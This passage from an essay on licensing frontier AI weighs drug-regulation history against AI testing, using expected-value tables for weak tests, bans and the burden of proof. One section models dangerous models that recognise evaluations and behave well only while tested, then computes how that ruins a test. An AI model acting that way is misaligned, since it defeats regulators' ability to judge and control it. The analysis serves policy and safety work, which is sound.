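Those delays are short compared with the time that good tests take. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. (Amodei replies that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.)

A staged plan can also stop at an early stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so a law that only made other companies copy them would not satisfy him. Khan worries that Congress could quickly override state laws such as SB 53 and then spend years building the federal tests meant to replace them, leaving neither in place in the meantime. Amodei would avoid this gap by letting states go further than the federal law in most areas.

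Learning in stages also conflicts with the veto that makes companies cooperate. If the FDA can demand good trials only because it controls sales, a reporting law without that power may collect a lot of poor evidence. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this with fines that scale with a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. These could give a company a reason to test properly before the government has much confidence in its own judgement.

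### A worked example

A calculation shows when a weak test is worth using. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and the test catches half of the dangerous models but wrongly fails 30% of the safe ones. Releasing a safe model gains 1 unit of benefit, and releasing a dangerous one loses H units.

With no gate, every model goes out. The expected value per model is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × H = 0.95 − 0.05H

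With the weak test, 70% of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones go out:

0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.5 × H = 0.665 − 0.025H

A ban has an expected value of 0 because no models are released. A strong test that catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones has an expected value of 0.855 − 0.0025H.

| Policy | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.45 | −0.05 | −1.55 |
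| Weak test | 0.415 | 0.165 | −0.585 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong test | 0.83 | 0.805 | 0.73 |

If only the weak test exists, having no gate is best when a dangerous release does 10 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The weak test is best at 20 times, and anywhere between 11.4 and 26.6, while a ban is best at 50. The strong test beats the other three options at every value in the table.

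Whether weak tests are better than none therefore depends on H. People who agree about the tests may still disagree about licensing because they differ on how bad a dangerous model would be or, since H is a ratio, on the benefits. The AI Now Institute complains that there is no consensus on what counts as a benefit from AI and little clear evidence of specific ones. Without that evidence, a regulator can't estimate H even for a harm it understands.

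The weak test looks poor to a company because 285 of the 310 models it refuses, out of 1,000, are safe. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to 3.6%. The test is still worth having at H = 20 because the 25 dangerous models it stops would have done so much damage.

The calculation assumes that a wrongly refused model is never released. Often the company could run another test or change the model and release it later. If a late release keeps half of its value, the weak test's expected value rises to 0.8075 − 0.025H, or about 0.56 at H = 10, which is better than having no gate. A quick appeal can therefore improve a weak licensing system as much as a better test can.

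### Recognition, false assurance and learning

Evaluation awareness can make the weak test useless. If 60% of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches 20% of them instead of 50%. Its expected value at H = 20 then falls to −0.135, which is worse than either a ban or no gate.

A test can be the best of the three options only if it fails a larger share of dangerous models than of safe ones. The weak test wrongly fails 30% of safe models. If 40% of dangerous models can recognise it, it also catches only 30% of the dangerous ones, which is no better than failing models at random. If 60% of dangerous models can recognise the strong test, it catches 38% of them, and at H = 50 a ban is better.

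False assurance has a similar effect. Suppose customers are less careful with a model that has passed, so a dangerous model does 1.5 times as much damage as it would without a licence. At H = 20 the weak test then scores −0.085, again worse than a ban or no gate. A regulator could limit this by publishing what it tested and how often the test is wrong, though customers may notice only that the model was approved.

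Learning over time matters even more. Assume companies produce 40 models in a row, and the government starts using the strong test once it becomes available. Until then, the government can license with the weak test, require reporting without a veto, or do neither. Suppose the strong test becomes available after 20 models with either licensing or reporting, and after 30 with neither.

| Policy until the strong test arrives | Total at H = 10 | Total at H = 20 |
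|---|---|---|
| License with the weak test | 24.9 | 19.4 |
| Require reporting only | 25.6 | 15.1 |
| Wait | 21.8 | 6.55 |

At H = 10, reporting does slightly better than licensing, because the strong test arrives just as soon and no safe models are refused in the meantime. But if the AI Now Institute is right that companies do their best testing when a sale depends on it, the strong test would arrive later under reporting. If it arrived even two models later, licensing would do better.

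Early licensing can also slow the science down. If companies learned to pass the weak official test and the agency stopped looking for a better one, the strong test might come only after 30 models. Licensing would then total 20.75 at H = 10, the lowest of the three. The FDA revised its rules on generic drugs several times over about 15 years, so an agency can improve a poor test it already uses. It needs the legal freedom to do so and staff who want to.

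These totals assume that gains can offset any loss, but some losses would be too severe to offset. Carpenter and Ezell raise this problem for their own approach, since the most severe harms "may create conditions from which it is hard to escape". Over 20 models, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 64% with no gate and 40% with the weak test. If the danger is that severe, neither reporting nor a weak licence is enough, and on these figures a ban is better until a strong test exists.

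A ban scores zero, however, only if nobody else releases a dangerous model in the meantime. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker rules. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for improving models more slowly instead, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the example, fewer models would then come out before the strong test arrives. Slowing down is attractive if tests improve with time and research, but less so if researchers need to have advanced models to learn how to test them.

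### Testing the drug precedent

The history of drug regulation offers some good evidence that licensing can come before the science is mature. Companies rarely ran randomised trials until the 1962 law required proof that drugs worked. Without that law, nobody would have had much reason to find out that nearly a third of the drugs already on sale lacked such proof. Within 30 years there were also standard tests for harm to the fetus and a workable rule for comparing generic drugs with the originals, both of which the FDA needed to make decisions.

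Other parts of the science owed little to American licensing. The median lethal dose, Teorell's equations for pharmacokinetics and the streptomycin trial all came from Europe, and Britain had no power to refuse a drug until 1971. Carpenter and Ezell write that American regulation depended heavily on concurrent developments in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, and that the National Cancer Institute's work was critical to the FDA's ideas about testing drugs in phases. A trial by the National Institutes of Health also exposed one of the FDA's worst mistakes when it showed that two approved heart drugs were killing people.

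Kapczynski's claim is therefore too strong if it means that licensing created drug science. Benamouzig and Carpenter's account is closer to the record. In it, modern drugs and systematic testing "co-evolved", and three forces shaped the rules: scientific innovation, demand for information about products, and political pressure after particular crises. Nobody can separate these forces cleanly, because we can't observe a United States that had the same science but never passed the 1962 law.

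The law was best at making companies use existing methods and at filling in the practical details. It was less reliable at producing a method where researchers had no good starting point. For example, licensing did not produce a standard for the early serums against meningitis and pneumonia, because a legal duty to test did not make the biology any easier.

Some gaps in AI testing resemble the unused randomised trial. Most of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed had no estimate of uncertainty, although the statistical methods for this are old. Uplift studies work, but they are expensive and companies do not have to run them. A licence could change both quickly. Evaluation awareness and loss of control are more like the meningitis serums, since nobody yet knows what a fully convincing test would be. The argument that licensing produces science is much weaker for these, which are among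 the dangers people most want a licence to prevent.

AI regulators also lack some of the independent help that drug regulators had. Once a drug was on sale, any hospital with enough patients could study it, and university pharmacologists could test it on animals. AI companies control access to their most capable models and know the most about how they work. Stein and Dunlop therefore want regulators to guarantee access for outside evaluators and to build up a group of experts in universities and government. This could begin long before regulators have a veto. The companies' control over access also weakens the case for waiting until the science matures, because outside researchers can do little to improve the tests without the models.

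### Who bears the burden of proof

Many tests of frontier models will end without a clear answer, as the novice biology trial did, and the law then has to say what happens. In this example, a test can give three results:

| Result | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 40% | 10% |
| Inconclusive | 50% | 50% |
| Clear fail | 10% | 40% |

If the company has to prove safety, only models that clearly pass are released. With one model in 20 dangerous, as before, the expected value is 0.38 − 0.005H. If the government has to prove danger, every model is released unless it clearly fails, and the expected value is 0.855 − 0.03H. Putting the burden on the government is better at H = 10 (0.56 against 0.33), but putting it on the company is much better at H = 50 (0.13 against −0.65).

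The two rules do equally well at H = 19, when a dangerous release would do 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good. This is because an inconclusive result is equally common among safe and dangerous models, so the odds that the model is safe stay at 19 to 1. If H is higher, the company should bear the burden of proof. This suggests that the burden should depend on the type of harm. A regulator might have to prove that a model gives too much bad tax advice, while the company has to prove that the model does not help people make a biological weapon.

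Deadlines also shift the burden. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a model would be approved by default if its evaluation was late, as drugs were under the 1938 law. The evaluator would have even less power than the FDA had then, because it could not refuse a model it had found dangerous. Making companies wait for a decision, as drug companies have had to since 1962, risks slow reviews, but AI regulators would have far fewer products to review. Khan counts about five frontier laboratories and thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A regulator with enough staff could reasonably accept a deadline for asking questions, as long as missing it did not mean automatic approval.

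Requiring a company to prove that its model is safe does not work well when no test can give a clear pass. If every result on loss of control is inconclusive, the requirement amounts to a ban, and officials under pressure to avoid one may accept whatever evidence the company has as proof. It would be more honest to follow the 1938 drug law and require the best tests reasonably available. The regulator would then certify that the company had tested the model properly, not that the model was safe, and could allow release to a few customers while doubt remained.

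If a model passes the best available tests and then causes harm, somebody still has to pay for the damage. In November Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability cannot ensure safety without regulation. Liability gives a company a reason to keep looking for problems after it has met the official standard. The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.
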